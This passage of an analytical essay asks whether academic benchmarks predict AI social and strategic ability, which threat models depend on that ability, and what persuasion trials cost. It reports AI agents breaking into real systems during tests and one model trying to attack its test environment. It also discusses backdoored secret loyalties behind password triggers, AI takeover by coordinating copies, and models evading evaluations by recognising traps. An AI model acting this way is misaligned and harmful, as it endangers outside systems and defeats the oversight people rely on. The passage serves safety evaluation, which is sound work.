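A model whose academic score is two standard deviations above average has an expected social score of 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 standard deviations above average. The typical error of that forecast is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of such models will have social scores between 0.4 and 2.8 standard deviations above average, so the model could be barely above average socially or far better than its academic score suggests.

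| Invented correlation | Variation left unexplained | Forecast for a model at +2 | Range for 95% of such models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.0 | −0.7 to 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 1.9 | 1.3 to 2.5 |

About one in four models with a forecast of 1.6 would actually be above 2.0. If a developer considers a model dangerous at 2.0, the forecast would make those models look safe. An error of this size matters a great deal when deciding whether to release a particular model, though it hardly matters when tracking the industry's progress.

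Forecasts are even less useful for comparing the newest models with each other. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly, because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. If the academic scores of this year's leading models varied only a quarter as much as those of all models, the relationship that gave a correlation of 0.8 overall would give only about 0.32 among the leaders. The forecast error would still be 0.6, but the differences to be detected would be much smaller.

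### Which tests go into the factor

Factor analysis can find only abilities that the included tests measure. Twelve benchmarks account for 80% of the weight in Epoch AI's first component. They include science questions, coding tasks, competition mathematics and computer-aided design, but none of the twelve requires a model to persuade or negotiate. The component may therefore reflect general ability across academic skills but not social ones.

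The Epoch Capabilities Index also excludes many competitive social tests. It accepts only scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out benchmarks that produce Elo ratings. Games such as Among Us and Werewolf often produce these ratings because a player's result depends on the opponents. Someone could convert the ratings into win rates against a fixed set of opponents, but would have to run those games first.

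An older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), shows that even tests on social subjects can differ greatly in how closely they follow general capability. It computed a general capability score for 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks and checked how closely scores on various safety tests followed it. It argued that if the two sets of scores rose together, a company could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

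| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking play in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests. By that standard, a test of moral knowledge largely measured the same thing as academic tests. They scored every test so that higher meant safer, so the negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to behave worse.

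MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensity, so they don't show that academic scores fail to predict what a model *can* do to other people. They show that a test's subject is a poor guide to whether its scores track academic scores. For example, the half of the social bias test BBQ with clear-cut questions correlated with capability at 0.77, while the half with ambiguous questions correlated at −0.37. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers have to measure such correlations and can't rely on intuition. That advice still holds, though the models in their study are now old.

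### Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind, or reasoning about what others think, is the social ability that researchers test most like an academic subject. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links it to strategic reasoning because it lets people anticipate, before they act, how others will react. In the classic false-belief test, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in one place, and someone moves it while he is out. The test-taker has to say where Maxi will look for it.

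Models soon did well on these stories, but their high scores meant less than they seemed to. The stories and their answers are widely available online, so models have probably seen them in training. *CEI* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 solved 95% of standard false-belief tasks in one study, while another researcher made performance collapse with trivial changes, such as making a container transparent so that the character could see what was inside. False-belief stories also test only part of theory of mind. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) notes that psychologists generally divide it into several components, while most tests of language models use these stories. *NICE* (2026) divides social intelligence as a whole into 11 dimensions and finds that few benchmarks attempt to cover them all.

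Theory-of-mind tests can check whether improvements in formal reasoning carry over to social reasoning. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, made large gains in mathematics and coding. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five of them with models from the same families that answer directly, using three theory-of-mind tests. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states, ToMATO uses conversations between characters, and HiToM covers beliefs about beliefs up to four levels deep and includes some characters who deceive. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the reasoning model scored than the model that answers directly.

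| Reasoning model and its comparison | ToMBench | ToMATO | HiToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini against GPT-4o | +0.6 | −3.0 | −6.0 |
| o3 against GPT-4o | +2.1 | −0.5 | +14.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | +3.8 | −3.3 | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning | +5.5 | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning | +2.1 | −1.8 | +9.4 |

More reasoning sometimes lowered scores. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that skill at formal reasoning does not fully transfer to social reasoning.

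But their setup may exaggerate the problem. Where they could, they limited each answer to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English text, so some of the errors may be answers that the limit cut off. Such cutoffs would also help explain why Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

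de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favorable conclusion with newer models, including GPT-5. They used established psychological tests along with new stories, based on the kinds of changes that had tripped up earlier models, which could not have been in the training data. Reasoning models coped better with altered stories and reworded prompts. de Haan and colleagues think these models find the right answer more reliably, without having gained a new kind of social reasoning.

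That distinction matters little to an evaluator, because a model that more reliably tracks what its victim believes is probably a better deceiver, however it does so. But both studies asked models questions about characters in a story or conversation, and neither tested whether the models could use the answers against a live opponent.

### Games against other models

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Ten models played 22 games against each other, and the rules of each game decided the winner, so no judge had to score a conversation. The paper then compares the models' game ratings with their scores on other tests, including MMLU-Pro, a hard exam of general knowledge and reasoning, and the theory-of-mind tests ToMBench and FANToM.

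| Type of game | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | With ToMBench | With FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or being a hidden traitor | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Simple repeated choices, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Bargaining, trading and sharing resources | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.41 |

Academic scores predicted performance in hidden-role games about as well as one half of an academic exam might predict the other, but they did not predict performance in economic games. With only ten models, these estimates are very uncertain. By a standard approximation, the true correlation with MMLU-Pro could be from about 0.4 to 0.95 for the hidden-role games and from about −0.7 to 0.6 for the economic ones. Still, the models ranged from one with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5-mini, and such a wide range of ability usually pushes correlations up, which makes the near-zero result for economic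 games harder to dismiss.

The result may reflect the design of the games as much as the models' abilities. In the bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens at stake. This lowered its rating because the player with the higher score wins, but a negotiator who gets 45% is better off than one who gets nothing. A test that counted what each side gained might have rated GPT-5-mini higher. Academic skill probably did help in Yale's negotiation tests, where better arithmetic seemed to explain part of GPT-5's lead.

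Other results are harder to attribute to scoring. The smallest model finished last overall but came first in three games, including one in which players bluff their way past an inspector. Across the four bluffing games, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came third and the 27-billion-parameter version came last. He and colleagues checked the ratings' consistency and found that chance alone did not explain why these kinds of games ranked the models differently.

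Even in a hidden-role game, a single rating can hide two different abilities. In Resistance, where players try to keep saboteurs off their team, GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at playing the honest side but only average as a saboteur. How often models protected a secret word or location correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with FANToM, a theory-of-mind test, but at only 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and a graduate-level science exam. A cheap written test may therefore be a reasonable substitute for some social tests if it measures theory of mind rather than academic ability.

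He and colleagues tested mostly small models, none from the current frontier. Nobody appears to have made the same comparison for contests that last weeks, or for how well a large set of recent models persuades real people.

### What human psychology can and can't add

Psychologists have debated a similar question about people for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. According to Krakauer, *g* typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, less than a general factor accounts for in most analyses of models. Tests of emotional ability, such as recognizing feelings in faces, generally correlate only moderately with *g*, so someone who excels at mathematics may still be a poor judge of character.

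Krakauer gives reasons to doubt both that social skill must be partly separate in models because it is in people, and that it must be less separate in models because their general factor is larger. Psychologists test people from a natural population, while each new model is a deliberate attempt to improve on the last. Early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at most things, which inflates the correlations between their scores. Developers also train their models on much of the same text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks.

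Models and people also have difficulty with different things. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use to study human thinking. On one, a set of pattern puzzles, people did much better with pictures than with symbols in text, while the models did better with text. On a memory game, people had trouble remembering what had happened, while models had the full history in their input but used it poorly. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty with the same versions of the tests as people.

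The models' combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, which supports a general factor. But scores on the picture puzzles alone, a classic measure of general intelligence in people, correlated with that average at only 0.09. General ability could therefore also predict skill at reading other people much less well, or much better, in models than in humans.

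### Checkable and open-ended work

The general factor may also be weakening, because training on problems with checkable answers favors mathematics and coding. Krakauer tracked four academic benchmarks over time and found that the first component's share of the variation peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The 64% figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

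Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. Long political and commercial strategies are also open-ended, though writing a research paper is different from negotiating. If Kapoor and colleagues are correct, academic scores will increasingly overestimate AI's ability to carry out such strategies.

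However, not all social skills are open-ended. A program can quickly score a price negotiation or a game of Werewolf, and He and colleagues suggest using the results of their games as rewards in training. A developer that did this could produce a model that bargains or deceives far better than one would expect from its academic scores.

Training can make a model more persuasive without raising its academic scores. Hackenburg and colleagues' system for choosing the most persuasive replies let a small model match GPT-4o at persuasion, but there is no reason to expect it to improve the model's mathematics or science. An evaluator who looked only at academic scores would have missed the improvement.

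## Which routes to catastrophe depend on social and strategic ability?

If academic scores do not reliably reveal social and strategic ability, it matters how much harm a model could do without that ability. Imagine a model that knows as much biology as a professor and programs better than anyone, but bargains, lies, reads people and plans against opponents only as well as an average adult. For each threat model, we can ask which steps this model would probably get wrong, and evaluators can then measure the abilities those steps require. If it would probably get every step right, the developer would learn little about that danger from testing its social and strategic ability.

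Real models don't fit this description, since they already out-argue most people in text. The exercise is only meant to separate abilities that often improve together. The answers also depend on who is in charge, because a human user can often supply the abilities a model lacks.

| Threat model | Step most likely to fail | Dependence on the model's social and strategic ability |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None of the model's own; the user deals with suppliers and accomplices | Low |
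| Cyberattack | None in a technical break-in; deceiving one particular person in a fraud | Low for break-ins, higher for fraud |
| Mass influence operation | Winning an audience that trusts the source | High |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Hiding a secret loyalty; none if the leader already commands automated forces | Varies by route |
| Runaway automation of AI research | None | Low at first |
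| Gradual loss of human influence | Taking over the top jobs, which may not be necessary | Low |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | Staying hidden and becoming safe from shutdown | High, though large numbers may partly compensate |

These are judgments about plans that nobody has carried out, and several of them change with the details.

### Weapons and hacking

In a biological attack, a person does the physical work and the model gives advice. The person has to choose, obtain and grow a pathogen, find a way to spread it, and avoid arrest. Some of this takes social skill, because a supplier may ask what an order is for and an accomplice may lose their nerve. But the person handles those steps, and a model with average social skill doesn't make them harder. Most would-be attackers lack scientific skill. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models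 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers have since used AI to create a synthetic virus. This is evidence of how AI can help experts, but not of whether it can replace expertise.

The answer changes if the model runs the plot itself, because it would have to hire people for the laboratory work, give each of them a believable reason for it, and spend months keeping them from comparing notes. A model with only average skill at deception might well fail at that.

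Hacking can need even less social skill. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical, the higher of the company's two cybersecurity thresholds. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

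In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. All the tests OpenAI described measure skill at finding and exploiting flaws. A model can therefore reach this level without anyone testing whether it can outwit a security team over several weeks.

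One of Astra's attacks took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. In a real attack, someone might first have to trick a person into opening the page, but average skill is enough when any victim will do. Suppose that each employee has a 2% chance of clicking on a link, independently of the others, and that the attacker writes to 200 of them. The chance that at least one clicks is

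1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

A fraudster who needs one particular finance director to approve a transfer can't make up for a low success rate by trying many people. With the same skill, the attempt would succeed only 2% of the time. Large frauds therefore depend on social ability much more than break-ins do.

### Influence operations

An influence operation has to produce content, reach an audience, change what people believe or do, and avoid removal by the platforms it uses. It causes a catastrophe only if those changes lead to something worse, such as a war or a government that nobody can vote out.

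A model only as persuasive as an ordinary person might still be able to change opinions on a large scale. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, ordinary people moved opinions about a third as far as the models did, but a model can hold a million conversations at once. Getting people to listen is harder. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had almost no effect over eight weeks, largely because it rarely had a chance to make its case.

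In October 2026, OpenAI said it had disrupted two campaigns that fit this pattern. Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents, but they also ran a front research center in Latin America, with local staff who apparently didn't know whom they worked for. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media seem to have drawn little attention. The operators did best when they borrowed the credibility of an institution or a news outlet. However, this is a small sample, and it includes only campaigns that OpenAI caught.

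Setting up a front, recruiting its staff and winning over editors takes deception, coalition building and months of planning. People did much of that work in the Russian campaign, and the need for people limits how many fronts a government can run. A model that could do this work alone might run hundreds. A test of how persuasive the model's essays are would not detect that ability.

### Seizing power with AI

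Someone who wants to seize a country usually needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey illegal orders and officials have to keep working, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass security tests and later carry out a coup. A few insiders could also reserve for their own use a model with superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

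A leader who replaces soldiers with machines no longer has to persuade soldiers. Someone who already commands an automated army needs AI systems that fight and administer well, and those systems could probably manage with average social skill. The difficult social step comes earlier, when generals, legislators and courts have to let machines controlled by one person take over these jobs. The leader handles that step, and people who reach high office tend to be unusually good at politics.

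A model with a secret loyalty may need more skill at deception. If it knows its real purpose, it has to deceive auditors in every test, perhaps for years, and an average liar would probably slip up. But its builders might hide the loyalty behind a trigger, such as a password. The model would then behave normally until it received the password, so it would not need to lie well.

Insiders who keep a powerful model for themselves to stage a coup would depend most on its social and strategic ability. If it were only average at strategy and persuasion, they would still have its weapons and hacking skills, but they would have to plan the coup and recruit allies themselves. Tests of strategy and persuasion would help show how much insiders could gain from exclusive access to a model.

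### Automated research and gradual loss of influence

In runaway automation of AI research, models design and train better models, which then do the same, until progress is too fast for anyone to check whether the results are safe. The work is writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Our imaginary model could do all of this, since no opponent is trying to stop it and the company supplies the computers and money.

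Poor judgment about which research directions to pursue could slow the automation of AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas and overlooked others, including neural networks, which they neglected for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, without a sudden moment when AI begins to improve itself. Even if they are right about the pace, a lack of social ability would not be the reason for it.

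Automated research could also supply the abilities our imaginary model lacks. A model that is average at strategy might help build one that excels at it, so a test of the first model would soon be out of date. But social skill may improve more slowly than coding. Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that gaining new capabilities can take trial and error, some of which has to wait for real-world feedback.

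People could gradually lose influence without any plot against them. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI does most of the work more cheaply, firms need fewer employees and governments depend less on taxing wages. People then have less bargaining power to demand a change of course.

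A model with average social skill might not replace chief executives or ministers, but most people don't hold such jobs and could still lose their bargaining power. Carlsmith makes the related point that if misaligned AI systems drove and controlled most economic and scientific growth, humans would be in a weak position even without a single dominant system. He compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, which have no power over their future even though no single human rules the world.

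### Takeover by a misaligned AI

The case that social and strategic abilities matter is strongest when a model acts against everyone's wishes, because it then has no human user to do the persuading and planning. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might use to take over. Two are strategizing and social manipulation, and the other four are mainly technical: improving its own intelligence, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

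Bostrom's scenario also depends on social and strategic ability. As Holden Karnofsky summarizes it in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the AI manipulates people and plans well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that humans could detect and stop. An AI that was good at hacking but lacked this judgment might act too early and fail.

Carlsmith sets a lower bar. He is concerned with systems that have three properties:

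- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans toward a goal by using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model of the world is good enough to show what gaining or losing power would lead to.

A system is strategically aware if it plans using predictions about the effects of its actions, such as resisting shutdown, that are roughly as accurate as a person's. An average adult can do that. Our imaginary model would therefore meet all three conditions if its goals led it to plan this way. Carlsmith's argument requires strategic ability, but that ability need not be superhuman.

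Carlsmith stresses, however, that an AI that wants power may not be able to get it. It would need computers to run on, money, and control of equipment, while people and other AI systems tried to stop it. It could steal some of these resources by hacking. But it would also have to hide what it was doing, perhaps behind a shell company or by impersonating people, and a system of average cunning might fail at that. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%. These personal estimates cover the whole argument, including whether anyone builds such systems.

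Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity with ordinary human ability, without superior cunning, if they all worked together against us. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run even more copies.

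An AI can make up for some lack of social skill by contacting millions of people, since a few might help it in return for money or a promise, just as a few employees click on a malicious link. But anyone who refuses can warn others. Karnofsky's scenarios also involve a good deal of deception. The AI copies recruit allies through manipulation and blackmail, or fake their work so that a company doesn't notice they are using its servers for something else.

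Large numbers also make secrets harder to keep. Suppose there are *n* copies, and each has an independent chance *p* of exposing the plan during a year. The plan stays secret with probability

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Even if each of 300 million copies has a one in 300 million chance of slipping, there is only a 37% chance that they all keep the secret. At one in a million per copy, secrecy is practically impossible.

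Karnofsky might reply that one slip would not stop the plan. He expects scattered incidents before a takeover, and thinks the world would go on using AI anyway. Copies of one model may also coordinate more easily than human conspirators. In the game So Long Sucker, four copies of Gemini 3 Flash took turns winning, although the model cheated its other opponents. But Karnofsky assumes that AIs across the world would coordinate, including those made by competing companies. The danger then depends on whether models can form and keep a secret alliance, an ability for which no major safety framework sets a level.

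### Why long-term strategy may give AI little advantage

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, expect AI to surpass people at many kinds of technical work but doubt that it would gain much from long-term strategy, because they think the world is too unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model beats a simple one by a wide margin over a few days, but over longer periods both do little better than the historical average. If politics and business work the same way, a plan with many clever moves will fail after the first few surprises. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* takes a similar view of prediction and adds that governments and companies will have competing AI systems.

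Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on the army's cognitive tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 above, but the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on raw intelligence, the top jobs would go to people with much higher scores.

This is reasonable evidence that the kind of intelligence exams measure has limited value in leadership, but not that leadership takes no skill. Companies may be paying for judgment about people, persuasion or the ability to hold a coalition together, which the army's tests probably didn't measure well. If so, a model could become much better at leading without its academic scores reflecting it.

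Training is another obstacle, because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the model reaches the end of a 100-step task 37% of the time, but the end of a 1,000-step task only about four times in 100,000, which leaves almost no successes to learn from. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try again, which a politician can't do.

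Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train agents that finish some tasks that take people more than a day. This weakens the argument about training. However, most of those tasks have checkable answers and no opponent, and a takeover might take years.

The argument about unpredictability has a different weakness. A good strategist can keep several options open and react quickly to changes, without needing to foresee everything. Unpredictability might then favor the side that reacts first, which could well be the AI.

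Barak and Edelman's best point is that a scheming AI would face people equipped with powerful AI tools for security, research and analysis. They think those tools could be just as good without long-term goals of their own. Karnofsky assumes that many of the AIs people rely on would join the scheming AI's side. He therefore disagrees with Barak and Edelman more about whether people's own AI systems would remain loyal than about how useful cunning is.

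### Testing a prediction from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor made a related, testable prediction that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible in both areas.

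Forecasting shows what they mean by a limit. Suppose that a candidate really has a 60% chance of winning an election. Forecasters often measure their errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 means that it didn't. Someone who says 60% will have an average error of

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

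Nobody can do better without information that changes the odds. Someone who says 70% does only slightly worse, at 0.25. When skilled people are this close to the right answer, even a perfect forecaster barely beats them.

The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, cited a projection that models would catch up with the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Results from Metaculus and ForecastBench suggest they did so about a year early. But the models have only drawn level, without a meaningful lead, and many of the questions in those contests aren't about geopolitics. If their scores stay level with the professionals' for several more seasons, that would support the idea of a limit, while a growing lead would refute it.

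*AI is Not Normal Technology* also questions whether anyone can tell where such limits lie. Its example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where people had been stuck at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The example is a good reason not to mistake a human limit for a natural one. But predicting what voters and governments will do differs from predicting protein shapes, because people react to published predictions.

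Persuasion is harder to judge because few studies test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. They criticized Google DeepMind's early persuasion tests for asking participants only what they believed, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. The same objection applies to newer results in which models beat champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising money. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues against Narayanan and Kapoor by citing a 2025 debate study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people when it had personal information about its opponent, but the objection applies to that study too.

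The quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues comes closer, because wrong answers cost people money. But the humans it compared with Claude were paid amateurs rather than trained manipulators.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites much graver cases, including the suicides of a fourteen-year-old and of a Belgian man who had spent weeks talking to a chatbot, and a man whose AI companion may have encouraged him to try to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases suggest that long relationships with a chatbot can contribute to terrible decisions, an effect that experiments lasting a few minutes would miss. They don't show how much the chatbots contributed, or whether a skilled human manipulator would have had more influence.

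The prediction about persuasion therefore remains largely untested. It matters for takeover because people are part of any system for controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think control will be much easier if superhuman persuasion is not a real danger. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their broader view that control can be sufficient without alignment (giving AI the right goals). If a model could persuade its overseers to grant it more access, restrictions on that access would offer much less protection.

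### The incidents of 2026

The most alarming incidents of 2026 involved hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Technical skill and recklessness were enough to cause them, without recruiting allies or waiting months for the right moment.

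OpenAI's response to Astra shows how a capability threshold can affect development. On August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after this warning and the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, held back its largest planned training run for longer, and expanded monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. The Preparedness Framework doesn't cover persuasion, so a similar result on persuasion would not have triggered any of these measures under it.

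OpenAI then built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks that gave models a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, which may well be true, since Astra also never tried to get around a separate automatic review of its actions.

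But Carlsmith warned that AI systems might produce fewer warning signs as they become more capable, even if their goals have not improved, because they can better predict which misbehavior people will notice. A model that recognized the trap would get the same perfect score as one that had no wish to attack. Telling them apart would require testing how well Astra can detect and deceive its testers, which is a measure of social and strategic ability.

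It would be easy to conclude from these incidents that the danger lies in hacking, but the number of incidents also depends on where people look. Roughly, the number that come to light is

attempts × chance of harmful behavior × chance that someone notices

Suppose developers run 10,000 hacking tests, a model breaks out in one of every 1,000, and monitors catch 90% of the breakouts. The developers will find about nine incidents. Now suppose they run 50 long manipulation tests, something goes seriously wrong in one of every 50, and someone notices 20% of the time. They will probably find none, even though the manipulation tests went wrong 20 times as often.

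The numbers are invented, but developers do run far more hacking tests than long tests of social ability. A break-in also leaves records on a computer, and its victim has a reason to complain, while someone who has been skillfully manipulated may never find out.

Ordinary use provides some evidence missing from tests. Bengio and colleagues estimated early in 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. If models often tried to talk people into causing large-scale harm without being asked, users would probably have noticed, which is a reason to think the propensity is rare. Ordinary use is much weaker evidence about capability, because hardly any conversations gave a model a political goal, with useful contacts and six months to pursue it.

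## Can these abilities be tested validly, and at what cost?

Even if social and strategic abilities matter, the present division of effort could be defended because they are harder to test. A biology exam takes an afternoon, has an answer key and can be reused on the next model. A persuasion trial needs thousands of people and gives a noisy result that may hold for only one topic in one country. That result is in percentage points, which nobody can convert into an amount of harm. Testers are also short of time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some now get days with a model before release instead of weeks.

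Also, a test improves safety only if some result would change what the developer does. If a company would monitor for fraud and influence operations regardless of a persuasion trial's results, it could skip the trial and spend the money on better monitoring, or on hacking tests whose results do trigger safeguards.

The last step of this argument is partly circular. Persuasion results rarely change a decision because most frameworks set no threshold for them, and they set no threshold partly because developers don't trust the tests. The claims about cost and validity are more serious.

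### What a persuasion trial costs

Suppose that a developer wants to know whether a new model changes opinions more than its last one did. Participants talk to one of the two models and then rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With a standard deviation of 25 and a difference of 3 points, *n* is about 1,090, so the trial needs about 2,180 people.

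*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar example for automated tests, in which a tester needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models at the same power and false-alarm rate. The sample sizes are close, but each question costs far less than each participant. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists a price of $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, two models could each write 1,000-token answers to all 969 questions for about $145. The persuasion trial would cost about $10,900 if each participant costs $5 in pay and fees. The developer can also reuse the questions for new models, but would have to recruit new participants for each one.

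The gap is much smaller for harder automated tests. Hugging Face estimates that running one agent through PaperBench, which asks it to replicate 20 machine learning papers, costs about $9,500. Testers can often shrink a set of exam questions 100- to 200-fold and still rank models in nearly the same order, but agent tests only 2- to 3.5-fold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, and Hugging Face estimates that repeating each run eight times for reliability would raise such a bill to $320,000. The price may keep rising, because *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power.

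Automated scores are noisy too. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the score differences between adjacently ranked models were not statistically significant.

The number of people a persuasion trial needs depends on what the developer wants to know. The table uses the same formula and standard deviation, and its first two differences come from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

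| What the trial has to detect | Difference (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| A model's effect compared with no persuasion | 12.9 | 59 |
| A model's lead over coached champion debaters | 4.1 | 584 |
| A modest gain over the previous model | 3 | 1,090 |
| A slight gain over the previous model | 1 | 9,811 |

A few hundred people per group are often enough to show whether a model has passed some human level, such as that of an expert persuader. Safety decisions are more likely to depend on that than on a one-point gain, which seldom decides them. Asking participants for their opinion beforehand also reduces the number needed. If their first and last ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variance, so a study that needed 1,090 people per group would need about 390.

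Testing in several settings raises the cost again, and one trial isn't enough because Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments gave different results across topics and countries. Repeating the 2,180-person trial for three topics in three countries would take 19,620 people and, at $5 each, cost about $98,000. Many university groups couldn't afford that, but it is small compared with the $50 million to $100 million that Hugging Face gives as the cost of training a frontier model. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, suggests that thorough capability testing may cost millions of dollars a year in any case. Cost is therefore a good reason for a leading developer to skip full trials on some minor releases, but not to skip them altogether.

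### Simulated people

Testers could save most of this money by using models in place of human participants. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation involves two parties. An attempt succeeds only if a real person changes their view, so a test with a simulated person is only as good as the simulation.

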